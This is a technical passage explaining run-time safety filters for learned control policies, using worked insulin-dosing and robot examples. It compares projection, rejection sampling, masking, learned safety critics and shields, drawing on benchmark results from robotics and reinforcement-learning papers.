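A program may return a dose even when the limits permit none. With a lower limit of 4 and an upper limit of 0, the formula min(max(a, 4), 0) gives 0 for every proposed dose a. Applying the limits in the opposite order, max(min(a, 0), 4), gives 4. The order therefore determines whether a patient with low glucose gets more insulin, but routine tests wouldn't reveal the difference, because the two formulas agree whenever the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one.

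For a single dose, the program can detect conflicting limits by checking whether the highest lower limit exceeds the lowest upper limit. Actions made up of several numbers need a more elaborate check, such as the exact test for groups of robots in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026). The designers still have to decide what the program should do when it finds a conflict.

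Designers can rank the rules. If the low-glucose rule comes first, the patient gets no insulin and the program breaks the limit on dose changes. Insulin systems commonly give this rule priority. The controller in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* suspends insulin below a set glucose level, regardless of its predictions. Ranking weakens the guarantee for lower-ranked rules. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) accepts this trade-off for less urgent collision limits.

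Another option is to relax the limits by an amount δ and penalise δ heavily. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) uses one δ for two conflicting limits. In the insulin example, the limits become x ≥ 4 − δ and x ≤ δ. The smallest workable δ is 2, which gives a dose of 2 units. This dose breaks both original limits and is a poor choice for a patient with low glucose.

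Separate penalties work better. Minimising w₁(4 − x)² + w₂x² gives

x = 4w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

If w₂, the weight on the low-glucose rule, is 99 times w₁, the dose is 0.04 units. As w₂ grows, the dose approaches zero but never reaches it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same effect in robots, where a squared penalty generally leaves a small violation at any finite weight. A dose this small would do little harm, but the rule has become a soft constraint.

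The third option is a fallback action chosen in advance. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), the filter cancels the robot's commanded movement if projection finds no acceptable correction. An insulin pump has no comparably neutral action. Repeating the last dose would give the patient another 5 units, and stopping insulin for long is dangerous in type 1 diabetes. Even a sensible fallback doesn't restore the original guarantee, as *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) points out for a drone.

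Often the best remedy is to write the rule more carefully. If the limit on changes applied only to increases, the permitted range would be 0 to 6 and the conflict would disappear. This suits insulin when blood glucose is low, but not a drug such as a vasopressor, which can be dangerous to stop suddenly.

Zhang and colleagues' study avoids the conflict because it describes no rule that stops insulin when glucose is low. The last dose always satisfies both of the study's bounds, so the permitted set is never empty. But the limit on changes also slows reductions. Suppose the last dose was 3.0 units and the controller forecasts low glucose and proposes 0 from then on. The layer gives 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units before it reaches zero, a total of 4.5 units that the controller would have withheld.

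The study also does not settle what the pump should do when sensor readings are missing, which is when the worst-affected patients had their poorest results. Among systems in use, OpenAPS returns to the patient's pre-programmed background rate when information is missing or contradictory. The Omnipod 5 pump gives no more than that rate after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a regulatory summary republished by Innolitics. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers of such controllers to show that therapy stays safe when devices lose contact with each other.

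### Approximate projection onto an exposure limit

A dose limit is a known number, so projection can meet it exactly. In *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories*, Han, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tried projection on a quantity their program had to estimate. Their model generates possible futures for simulated cancer patients under a given treatment plan. The researchers wanted to keep drug exposure, the amount of drug remaining in the body, at or below 3.

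The model represents a patient's condition as a list of 16 numbers, z, and a function Ĉ(z) estimates exposure from them. If the estimate is above 3, the program shifts z:

z ← z − [max(0, Ĉ(z) − 3) / (‖∇Ĉ(z)‖² + ε)] ∇Ĉ(z)

This is the one-limit formula with ∇Ĉ(z), the local slope of the estimate, in place of g. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Because Ĉ can curve, a single step may miss the limit, so the program repeats the step three times.

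A one-dimensional example shows how three steps can leave exposure above the limit. Suppose exposure equals z², the limit is 3, and z starts at 3, so exposure starts at 9. Ignoring ε, the three steps reduce exposure to 4, then 3.06, then 3.0003. More steps would bring it closer to 3 but never below.

Han and colleagues tested 512 simulated patients under a plan of constant treatment. The share of states over the limit fell from 89.6% to 1.0% with the simulator's treatment-persistence parameter at 0.9, but only from 92.8% to 27.7% with it at zero. These are single runs, and the percentages don't distinguish a trivial excess from a large one. Still, a method that leaves more than a quarter of states over the limit provides no hard guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that a limited number of steps can leave violations and that the program needs a further check afterwards.

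More importantly, the projection changes the simulated patient but not the doses. In this simulator, each step keeps about 78% of the existing exposure and adds the new dose, so a constant dose of 1 would raise exposure to about 4.5 no matter how the program adjusts z. The generated patient would appear to be within the limit even though the treatment plan exceeded it.

Han and colleagues mention blocking excessive doses as an alternative, and the exposure equation makes an exact dose limit possible:

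dose ≤ 3 − 0.78 × current exposure

At an exposure of 3, the highest permitted dose is 0.66, and ordinary projection onto this limit would keep the calculated exposure at or below 3. But the calculation is only as accurate as the assumed clearance rate. In a patient whose body keeps 90% of the drug at each step instead of the assumed 78%, a steady dose of 0.66 would eventually raise the real exposure to 6.6, more than twice the exposure limit.

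## A robot arm and a new obstacle: rejection sampling against projection

Projection picks the permitted action nearest to the proposal, but the policy itself might almost never choose that action. This can make a robot arm fail its task, because a motion altered just enough to clear an obstacle may no longer reach the object the arm was meant to pick up. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) compares projection, rejection sampling and several other methods on this problem. It also tests the authors' own method, CS-Pi, which combines projection with rejection sampling.

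The policies are flow-matching models, which turn random noise, in small steps, into a short sequence of arm movements. Different noise gives different motions, so the same policy may move past a cup on the left one time and on the right the next. The obstacle appears only when the arm is in use, and the permitted set contains every motion that doesn't touch it.

Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted motions that were plausible as well as safe. They measured plausibility by log-likelihood under the policy, which is higher for motions the policy is more likely to generate. The policy learned the task from demonstrations, so a motion it would hardly ever generate may be jerky or miss the target.

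### The methods and the tasks

CS-Pi works in a loop:

1. The program draws a motion from the policy and uses it if it is safe.
2. Otherwise it projects the motion to the nearest safe one.
3. It mixes random noise into the projected motion, with more noise if the projection moved it a long way.
4. It runs the policy from this noisy starting point to get a new motion, then checks that one.

The projected motion has a weight of k / (k + δ) in the mix, where δ is the distance the projection moved it and k is a setting. With k near zero, each round starts from almost pure noise, as in rejection sampling. With a very large k, the method is almost the same as projection. If no round produces a safe motion (the limit was five rounds on the shelf task), the program projects the last motion and executes the result.

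Gradient guidance, the most common alternative, pushes the half-formed motion away from obstacles at every step. It calculates the push from the policy's average prediction of the final motion. If the policy could still pass an obstacle on the left or the right, that average may run straight through it. Trust Sampling limits how far these pushes can go, while SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher correct the half-formed motion with safety conditions from control theory.

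In the simplest task, a point crosses a plane with obstacles in six layouts. In the second, a simulated arm with seven joints moves among 10 or 16 spheres, though its training included these two layouts. In the shelf task, the same arm must move a cube from a shelf to a table, with new obstacles in five arrangements and 150 trials per method. Finally, a real arm must put an apple on a plate. The table gives the share of runs that finished without a collision.

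| Method | Plane | 10 spheres | 16 spheres | Shelf | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 5.2% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2% | 23.6% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 25% |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9% | 77.0% | 38.7% | 53.3% | 20% |
| Rejection sampling | 79.4% | 56.7% | 14.1% | 34.7% | Not tested |
| Projection | 99.8% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 55.3% | 40% |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0% | 36.4% | 7.4% | 13.3% | Not tested |
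| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2% | 61.8% | 21.9% | 44.7% | Not tested |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 81.3% | 55% |

### Safe but useless, or useful but unsafe

On the shelf, projection and rejection sampling failed in opposite ways. With projection, the arm collided in only 6% of runs, but it reached its goal in 58.7%, compared with 75.3% for the policy alone. The correction often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle. Gradient guidance lowered both rates further, to 0.7% for collisions and 32% for reaching the goal.

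With rejection sampling, the arm reached its goal in 68% of runs but collided in 38.7%. A correct check never accepts a colliding motion, so most of these collisions presumably happened when the program used up its 100 draws and the arm moved anyway. Rejection sampling also called the network about 36 times as often as the policy alone. CS-Pi called it only 13% more often than the policy alone, but took 1.6 times as long as plain projection because of the time it spent on projections.

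The 81.3% is probably a little high, because four further evaluations with the same main setting gave between 70.7% and 78.7%. CS-Pi was also the only method in the comparison with a final projection to fall back on. Without that fallback, it succeeded in 74.0% of runs, still well ahead of the projection method. A fairer test of rejection sampling would have included the same fallback.

The evidence from the real arm is much weaker. Each method had 20 runs, so 55% against 40% means 11 successes against 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CS-Pi needed its final projection in only 4.8% of decisions, but those decisions were spread over 15 of the 20 runs. After the projection, the planned motion typically still overlapped an obstacle by about 10 mm. The arm also lagged behind its commands by about 50 mm, so it could hit something even when the planned motion avoided every obstacle.

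On the shelf, a typical CS-Pi motion was about as plausible as one from the policy alone. The median log-likelihood was 9.68 for CS-Pi, 10.00 for the policy alone and 8.45 for projection. CS-Pi had a higher mean than the policy alone, 17.96 against 15.02, but a few extreme values dominate the means.

A simpler test shows why redrawing helps. The policy had two equally likely clusters of actions, and an obstacle covered one of them. Of the 241 draws that landed in the blocked cluster, rejection sampling moved 92.5% to the open cluster and CS-Pi moved 85.9%. Projection moved none and left them all at the edge of the obstacle, where the policy would rarely have put them.

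The same thing could happen with drugs. Suppose a policy gives either about 6 units of insulin or none, and the cap is 3 units. Projection reduces the 6 to 3, a dose the policy would never propose, while rejection sampling redraws until it gets zero. The zero is more plausible, but the patient may need the 3 units. Plausibility here means agreement with the policy, so it is only as reliable as the policy.

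### What redrawing does to the policy

Let p be the acceptance probability in state s. A permitted action a can be accepted on the first draw, on the second after one failure, and so on. Its final probability is therefore

q(a) = π(a | s) + (1 − p)π(a | s) + (1 − p)²π(a | s) + … = π(a | s) / p

Forbidden actions have a final probability of zero. This is the policy conditioned on the permitted set.

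Among all the distributions that obey the limit, q is also the closest to the original policy in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For any distribution r over permitted actions, the relative entropy is

D(r‖π) = Σ r(a) log( r(a) / π(a | s) )

On the permitted set, π(a | s) equals p·q(a). Substituting this gives

D(r‖π) = D(r‖q) − log p

The term D(r‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when r and q are the same. So q is the closest permitted distribution, at a distance of −log p. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) takes q as the ideal output distribution for a text generator that must always satisfy a constraint.

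In the insulin example, where the policy proposes doses from Normal(6, 2), rejection sampling's distance from the policy is 0.17 under the cap of 8 and 2.71 under the cap of 3. By the same measure, projection is infinitely far from the policy, because it gives the cap itself a positive probability, while a Normal distribution gives any single dose a probability of zero. Staying close to the policy is not the main concern under the cap of 3, though, because the policy proposes an average of 6 units to patients who should get at most 3.

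Redrawing whole multi-step plans gives a different distribution of plans from masking forbidden steps one at a time. Suppose a treatment can begin with drug A or drug B, with equal probability. After A, the policy's next step is forbidden 90% of the time, and after B it never is. Masking each step leaves A as the first drug in 50% of plans. Rejecting whole plans reduces that to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%, because most plans that begin with A fail the check. Kim and colleagues describe the same effect in text, where banning a word at each step ensures that it never appears but distorts the rest of the output.

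### How many draws it takes

The program always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again. The mean number of draws m therefore satisfies

m = 1 + (1 − p)m, so m = 1/p

Each draw is independent, so the chance that K draws all fail is (1 − p)^K.

Under the 3-unit cap, where p is 0.067 and the mean is about 15 draws, the chance that ten draws all fail is 0.933^10, or 50%. Reducing the chance that every draw fails to 1% takes 67 draws, and reducing it to one in a million takes 200. Under the 8-unit cap, ten draws all fail about once in 100 million attempts.

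A simple dosing program can make 200 draws almost instantly, but rejection sampling is harder for robots because each action contains many numbers. On the shelf task, an action sets seven joints at 16 moments, which takes 112 numbers. If each number independently had a 90% chance of being acceptable, the whole motion would pass about once in 133,000 draws. The true figure would differ because real joint positions depend on one another. Still, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes low acceptance rates in high dimensions as the main difficulty with rejection sampling.

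Rejection sampling can also need far more draws when the policy has a smaller standard deviation. If the standard deviation in the insulin example were 0.5 units instead of 2, a dose of 3 units would be six standard deviations below the mean, and the program would need about a billion draws.

### When the draws run out

Any real program has to stop sampling at some point, so it needs a fallback action. It could call a clinician, give a preset dose or project the last proposal. Executing that proposal even though it was rejected would remove the guarantee, as the shelf collisions suggest.

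Failures also concentrate in unusual cases. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have kidney failure and the program allows ten draws. The fallback is then needed for only 0.5% of all patients, but for half of those with kidney failure. A fallback tested mainly on ordinary patients would therefore be used almost entirely on patients with kidney failure.

With 10 spheres, the policy alone succeeded 8.9% of the time, and rejection sampling made an average of 39 draws per attempt. If each draw had an 8.9% chance of acceptance for every start and goal, all 39 would fail only about 3% of the time. But rejection sampling failed in 43% of attempts, probably because some start and goal positions were easy while others had almost no chance of a safe draw. On the shelf, rejection sampling's success rate also varied with the layout, from 83.3% with a single pillar in the way to 16.7% with obstacles around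 the lowest rung.

### When the check is learned

A program can test exactly whether a dose exceeds 3 units, although that limit may be wrong for the patient. Checking a motion against known obstacles can be nearly as reliable. For many hazards, however, no one can write such a test, so some researchers have trained a second network to do the checking.

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a "safety critic", which estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a failure, such as a robot falling over. The critic is trained on practice in a setting where failures do little harm. While the robot then learns a harder task, the program rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell in about 5% of attempts, roughly a third of the rate without the critic.

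Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is correct, that its training data cover the states and actions of the new task, and that a safe action always exists. They state that their experiments do not rely on these assumptions. They also leave open how to handle situations unlike the critic's training data, where a safety check matters most.

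Redrawing can turn a small error rate in the critic into a large share of unsafe actions. Suppose 90% of a policy's proposals are unsafe. The critic wrongly passes 5% of the unsafe ones and correctly passes 90% of the safe ones. On a single draw:

- the chance of passing an unsafe action is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045;
- the chance of passing a safe action is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090.

A filter that draws once and uses a fallback if the critic rejects the draw would execute an unsafe action 4.5% of the time. A program that redraws until something passes would do so a third of the time, because 13.5% of draws pass the critic, including the 4.5% that are unsafe. If every proposal is unsafe, the program has a 99.4% chance of accepting one within 100 draws, assuming the critic's errors are independent. Each extra draw gives a learned check another chance to accept an unsafe action, whereas extra draws can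 only help when the check is exact.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried to counter such errors by training the critic to overestimate risk. Their program draws up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But picking the lowest estimate favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated, and executing actions above the threshold makes the limit soft.

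### Training for a higher acceptance rate

Developers can also retrain the policy to propose permitted actions more often. In ARAM, the method of Hung and colleagues, a forbidden proposal during training incurs a penalty and leaves the situation unchanged. They prove that this doesn't change which permitted policy is best. The check still uses the exact rule, so the penalty affects only how often the program has to redraw.

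Across eight tasks in robot control and resource allocation, 72% to 100% of ARAM's proposals were permitted. The range was 4% to 93% for a method that relied on projection and 16% to 87% for one that used constrained training. One competing method matched or beat ARAM on several tasks, but it had to solve many more optimisation problems during training. In use, ARAM took 45 to 64 seconds per million actions in four robot tasks, compared with 67 to 303 seconds for the four alternatives timed.

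An average acceptance rate doesn't show whether rejections are concentrated in particular states. A policy with a 99% rate might have a 99% chance of success in every state, in which case ten draws would almost never all fail. It might instead always succeed in 99% of states and never in the rest, where more draws would not help. Hung and colleagues kept a projection step as a fallback in their tests, which covers both possibilities.

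Constrained training and rejection sampling work well together. In the insulin example, constrained training produced a policy of Normal(2, 0.6), which still exceeded the 3-unit cap in 4.8% of proposals. Rejection sampling would remove those doses and require only 1.05 draws on average. Ten draws in a row would all exceed the cap less than once in a trillion attempts.

Kim and colleagues give this combination a precise justification. Let g be the original policy conditioned on the permitted set, b a retrained policy with acceptance probability p_b, and g_b the result of applying rejection sampling to b. Then

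D(g‖b) = D(g‖g_b) − log p_b

Both terms on the right are at least zero, so training that brings b closer to g tightens the limits on both the distortion and the number of draws. Kim and colleagues also explain that training alone can't guarantee that text meets a constraint, because standard fine-tuning never reduces a word's probability to exactly zero. A forbidden sentence therefore remains possible.

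### Setting the limit from past outcomes

Sometimes no one can say in advance which actions are harmful, but there is an older policy with an acceptable record. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use that record to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one. With π₀ as the old policy and π₁ as the new one, the combined policy is proportional to

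min( π₁(a | s), β·π₀(a | s) )

As β increases, the combination moves from close to the old policy to close to the new one. The program can sample from the combination by rejection sampling, drawing an action from π₁ and accepting it with probability min(1, β·π₀ / π₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two policies choose among three doses and β is 2.

| Dose | Old policy | New policy | Smaller of new and 2 × old | Combined policy |
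|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 50% | 10% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 4 units | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50.0% |
| 6 units | 10% | 60% | 20% | 33.3% |

The program accepts every draw of 2 or 4 units and one in three draws of 6. The highest dose is still possible, but about half as common as under the new policy.

To choose β, the researchers calculate a weighted rate of harm from outcomes recorded under the old policy, giving more weight to actions that the combined policy would take more often. As a precaution, they include one imaginary future case with the worst possible outcome. They then raise β step by step and stop before the estimated rate exceeds a chosen tolerance α.

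The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data:

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε

Here B is the greatest possible harm in one case, and ε measures how much the chosen β would change if one data point were replaced. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%.

The proof assumes that the old policy's true risk is at most α, that the mix of situations stays the same, and that the probabilities under both policies are known. It also uses exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so the experiments use approximations. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is an average over situations and is less informative about any individual decision.

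In one experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, and the method kept violations at the 20% target. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a synthetic imitation of protein design. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals soon became unusable. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer trials. A third experiment tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from a model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target, but it did not control a policy.

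The method suits these experiments because a failed design wastes only one trial. For drug doses, even a 5% tolerance would be a soft constraint, and a known maximum dose would still need a separate, exact check.

### Picking the best of several draws

Many papers use "rejection sampling" for a different procedure, best-of-n sampling, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* points out. In this procedure, the program makes a fixed number of draws, scores them all and takes the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses it as an approximate form of rejection sampling with a limited number of draws. The difference is crucial for a hard limit because best-of-n always returns an action, even if every draw is forbidden.

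Suppose a best-of-n program draws ten insulin doses from Normal(6, 2) and picks the lowest as the safest. The chosen dose averages 2.9 units, just under the cap of 3, but half the time all ten draws exceed the cap, so the chosen dose does too. Rejection sampling with ten draws fails equally often, but the program detects the failure and can call a clinician. Best-of-n also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted doses. With 100 draws, the lowest would average about 1 unit, which could leave a patient undertreated.

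## A simulated quadrotor: replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

The robot arm tests checked each planned motion against known obstacles. A drone is harder to keep safe because it has momentum, so a command that does no harm now can leave it moving too fast for any later command to prevent a crash. Krasowski and colleagues compared three run-time methods on problems of this kind in a benchmark first posted in 2022. All three used the same verified safe set, so differences in their results reflect how each one changes an unsafe action.

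The benchmark has two simulated tasks. A pendulum must balance upright, and a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, must hover at a fixed point while small random gusts push it. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state, two each for position and velocity and one each for tilt and rate of tilting. The researchers trained policies with five learning algorithms, ten times each from different random starts. They concentrated on the drone, where the methods differed more clearly.

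### A set the system never has to leave

A small invented system shows how to build a safe set. Its state is a single number s, which must stay between −3 and 3. At each step the state changes to

1.5s + a + w

where a is the controller's action, between −1 and 1, and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. Without control, the state drifts further and further from zero.

At s = 2.5 the system is within its limits, but no action can keep it there. Even with the strongest correction, a = −1, and no disturbance, the state moves to 2.75 and then to 3.125. The safe set must therefore be smaller than the range from −3 to 3. If r is the edge of the set, the strongest correction and the worst disturbance take the system from r to 1.5r − 1 + 0.1, which is no greater than r as long as r is at most 1.8. So from any state between −1.8 and 1.8, some action keeps the system in that range whatever the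 disturbance does. Control engineers call such a range a robust control invariant set.

An action counts as verified if every state it could lead to lies inside the set:

|1.5s + a| + 0.1 ≤ 1.8

At s = 0 every action passes. At s = 1 only actions between −1 and 0.2 pass, and at s = 1.8 only −1 does.

A short induction turns this one-step check into a lasting guarantee:

1. The system starts inside the set, so at least one verified action exists.
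2. The filter executes a verified action, and by definition every possible next state is inside the set.
3. A verified action therefore exists at the next step too, and the argument repeats.

The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for both a fully trained network and an untrained one that acts at random. The method can therefore protect a system during training as well as afterwards.

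For the drone, Krasowski and colleagues described the safe set by a list of linear limits, Cs ≤ q. For each proposed action, a program calculates a region that contains every possible next state, with centre c and a spread that the matrix G describes. The action passes if

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where 1 is a column of ones. This is the same test as in the small example, the centre plus the largest possible deviation. It works for six state variables, but the researchers found that writing the set as linear limits becomes too expensive for systems with many more.

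### Three ways to change an action

Suppose the invented system is at s = 1 and the policy proposes the action 0.8. That action fails the check because the highest verified action is 0.2.

**Replacement** discards the proposed action and executes a verified one instead. The benchmark included two versions. One draws uniformly from the whole verified range, here −1 to 0.2. The other uses a failsafe controller that engineers designed in advance. Rejection sampling also replaces the action, but it draws the new one from the policy.

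**Projection** executes the nearest verified action, 0.2.

**Masking** restricts the choice before the policy makes it. With a list of discrete actions, the program simply removes the unverified ones. No method existed for continuous actions, so the researchers proposed one that squeezes the full range of actions into the verified range. If the verified actions run from l to u, a choice of a becomes

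l + (a + 1)(u − l) / 2

The 0.8 becomes 0.08. Unlike the other two methods, this one changes even proposals that were already safe, so 0 becomes −0.4. The benchmark's version also requires the full range and the verified range to have the same centre. In this example, that would leave only −0.2 to 0.2 and exclude the strong corrections that the system may need.

### What the benchmark found

Policies using any of the three methods never left the safe set, during or after training. Without a filter, the final quadrotor policies from the three algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%. Their rewards were far lower than those of the filtered policies, so they had probably not learned to hover. A competent unfiltered policy would have made the contrast smaller.

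On average across the five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random verified ones earned the highest reward and changed far fewer actions than projection did, but the results for individual algorithms are less consistent. The table gives the average reward in the final quadrotor test (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

| Learning algorithm | Projection | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement |
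|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.25, changed 26% | −0.19, changed 12% | −0.26, changed 5% |
| SAC | −0.20, changed 52% | −0.15, changed 5% | −0.21, changed 17% |
| PPO, continuous | −0.31, changed 47% | −0.39, changed 23% | −0.27, changed 27% |

With continuous PPO, random replacement did worse than projection. Masking varied even more across algorithms. Its reward was −0.16 with TD3, the best in that row of the table, and −0.43 with continuous PPO, the worst in its row. An average over five algorithms is a weak basis for a general ranking, and an engineer who has already chosen an algorithm would do better to look at its results.

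### Trouble at the edge

Projection has a high intervention rate partly because its corrections can leave the state at the edge of the safe set, where few actions pass the check. In the invented system, projecting 0.8 to 0.2 moves the state from 1 to 1.7, give or take the disturbance. At 1.7 the verified actions run only from −1 to −0.85, a range of 0.15, down from 1.2 a step earlier, so the next proposal will very likely fail the check. Projection then gives −0.85, which leaves the state at 1.7 again, and the system can stay at the edge for as long as the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions.

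Random replacement usually moves the system further inside. Its average action at s = 1 is −0.4, which leads to a state of about 1.1, where more than half of the action range is still available. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same pattern in experiments. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, projection was left with a very small verified set.

Rounding errors can also make projection fail at the edge. At exactly 1.8, the invented system has one verified action, −1. If a rounding error makes the state 1.8001, the system needs an action of −1.00015, which is stronger than it can produce, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Small numerical errors caused such failures in the benchmark too. When this happens, the system has to reuse an earlier solution or switch to a failsafe controller, so projection still needs a replacement method as a fallback. The researchers advise against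 projection unless a suitable formulation already exists, and suggest that future versions aim for a point slightly inside the set.

### What to record when the filter steps in

A learning algorithm improves the policy from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the filter changes 0.8 to 0.2, someone has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues tested four answers:

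- the proposed action, 0.8, with the reward that 0.2 earned;
- the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from that reward;
- the executed action, 0.2, with its own reward;
- two records, one for the executed action and one for the proposed action with the penalty.

Recording the executed action pairs the result with the action that produced it, 0.2. But the policy did not choose 0.2, and some algorithms, including PPO, assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. With continuous PPO and random replacement, recording the executed action raised the final intervention rate from 23% to 86%. TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, and its rate fell from 12% to 7%.

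The penalty worked best on average, even as a simple constant, but its effect varied widely. With projection, it cut interventions from 46% to 2% of steps for a version of PPO with discrete actions, but only from 52% to 49% for SAC.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why a penalty should help. At s = 1, proposals of 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0.2, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. The researchers call this action aliasing. An algorithm that improves its policy by following the slope of the estimated reward finds no slope here, and nothing pushes the policy from 0.9 back towards the verified range. A penalty proportional to the squared distance restores the slope:

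penalty = k(a − executed action)²

With k = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for the proposal of 0.3 and 0.49 for the proposal of 0.9. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also discourages actions that lead to interventions several steps later, so the policy can learn to stay away from the edge.

Designers can also build the projection into the policy as its last layer, so that the algorithm can calculate the slope, meaning how much the executed action changes when the proposal changes. For a blocked proposal in this example, that slope is exactly zero, so it gives the algorithm no guidance. If the filter stays outside the policy, the algorithm has to estimate the slope from data, and errors in the estimate can help by chance. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3 and no penalty, the built-in filter did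 clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and some training runs did not converge. With a suitable correction, it matched or beat the outside filter, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

A penalty can be too large. On the pendulum, heavier penalties made the outside filter's results significantly worse. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, every correction slightly reduced the performance of A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions partly at random. In principle, the best safe policy is still the best one under the penalty, as with ARAM's penalty for forbidden proposals. But a policy that explores at random near the edge of the safe region will often cross it, and under a heavy penalty it learns to stay away from the edge even when the best route runs along it.

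### A filter that costs nothing in the end

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, a filter need not reduce performance, despite what these difficulties suggest. A policy trained with a filter can earn the same long-run reward as the best policy that never fails.

Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the system can avoid failure for ever. A safe action is one whose every possible result lies in Ω. The theorem requires a perfect filter φ, which has two properties:

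1. Whatever the policy proposes, φ returns a safe action.
2. If the proposal is already safe, φ leaves it alone.

The proof compares two equations. Under the filter, the best achievable value V(s) satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. As a runs through all the actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The first property keeps every unsafe action out, and the second lets every safe action through. The equation is therefore the same as

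V(s) = max over safe actions b of { r(s, b) + γE[V(s′)] }

which defines the value of the best policy that never fails. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

Training must start inside Ω. The system, the rewards and the filter must not change over time, and the same filter must stay in place when the policy is deployed. The learning algorithm must also meet its own conditions for convergence, such as trying enough different actions.

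The theorem doesn't depend on which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so random replacement and projection should eventually reach the same performance, and no penalty should be necessary. The quadrotor policies differed because the theorem describes the limit of training, and those policies trained for only 200,000 steps. Action aliasing doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes that policy harder to find.

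An over-cautious filter breaks the second property. Suppose the invented system earns a reward equal to s at every step. The best safe policy holds the state around 1.7, since the disturbance could push any higher state out of the set. If the designer restricts the system to the range from −1 to 1, the best it can do is hold the state around 0.9. The system is still safe and training can still converge, but only to the best policy this filter allows, which earns about half as much. More training can't recover the difference. The size of the loss depends on the task. If the reward were highest at s = 0, the same restriction would barely reduce the reward.

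Nearly all practical filters have this flaw, including the check in the quadrotor benchmark. The theorem covers only a perfect filter and does not quantify the loss from an imperfect one, although Oh and colleagues say that a "sufficiently permissive" filter is enough.

They tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes to a stop without an accident. This filter had no violations across five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final policies did at least as well as policies trained without it. The other filter, which relies on a neural network's estimate of whether a state is safe, allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the unfiltered methods. The results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem directly. The first filter rejects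 any action after which its fallback policy can't stop the car safely, even if a better fallback could.

### Shields from temporal logic

A 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues established the word "shield" in this field. Krasowski and colleagues describe the paper as one of the earliest on provably safe reinforcement learning. Its rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, with terms such as "always", "never" and "until".

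An invented medical rule of this type is "after drug A, never give drug B until two days have passed". A program translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks how much of the rule is currently in force. Here the automaton only needs to count the days remaining. Once that count is part of the patient's state, the rule becomes an ordinary action constraint that forbids drug B whenever the count is above zero. A rule filter that checks each order separately would miss this hazard, just as a cap on single insulin doses misses three doses in an hour.

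For rules about outcomes, the program also needs a model of how the system responds to actions, and it searches the combined model for actions that could make a violation unavoidable. In the 2018 design, the policy submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked action that passes. If none passes, it executes a random verified action. The main drawback is that the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits small problems, such as a robot on a grid of squares.

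### Shields with a risk budget

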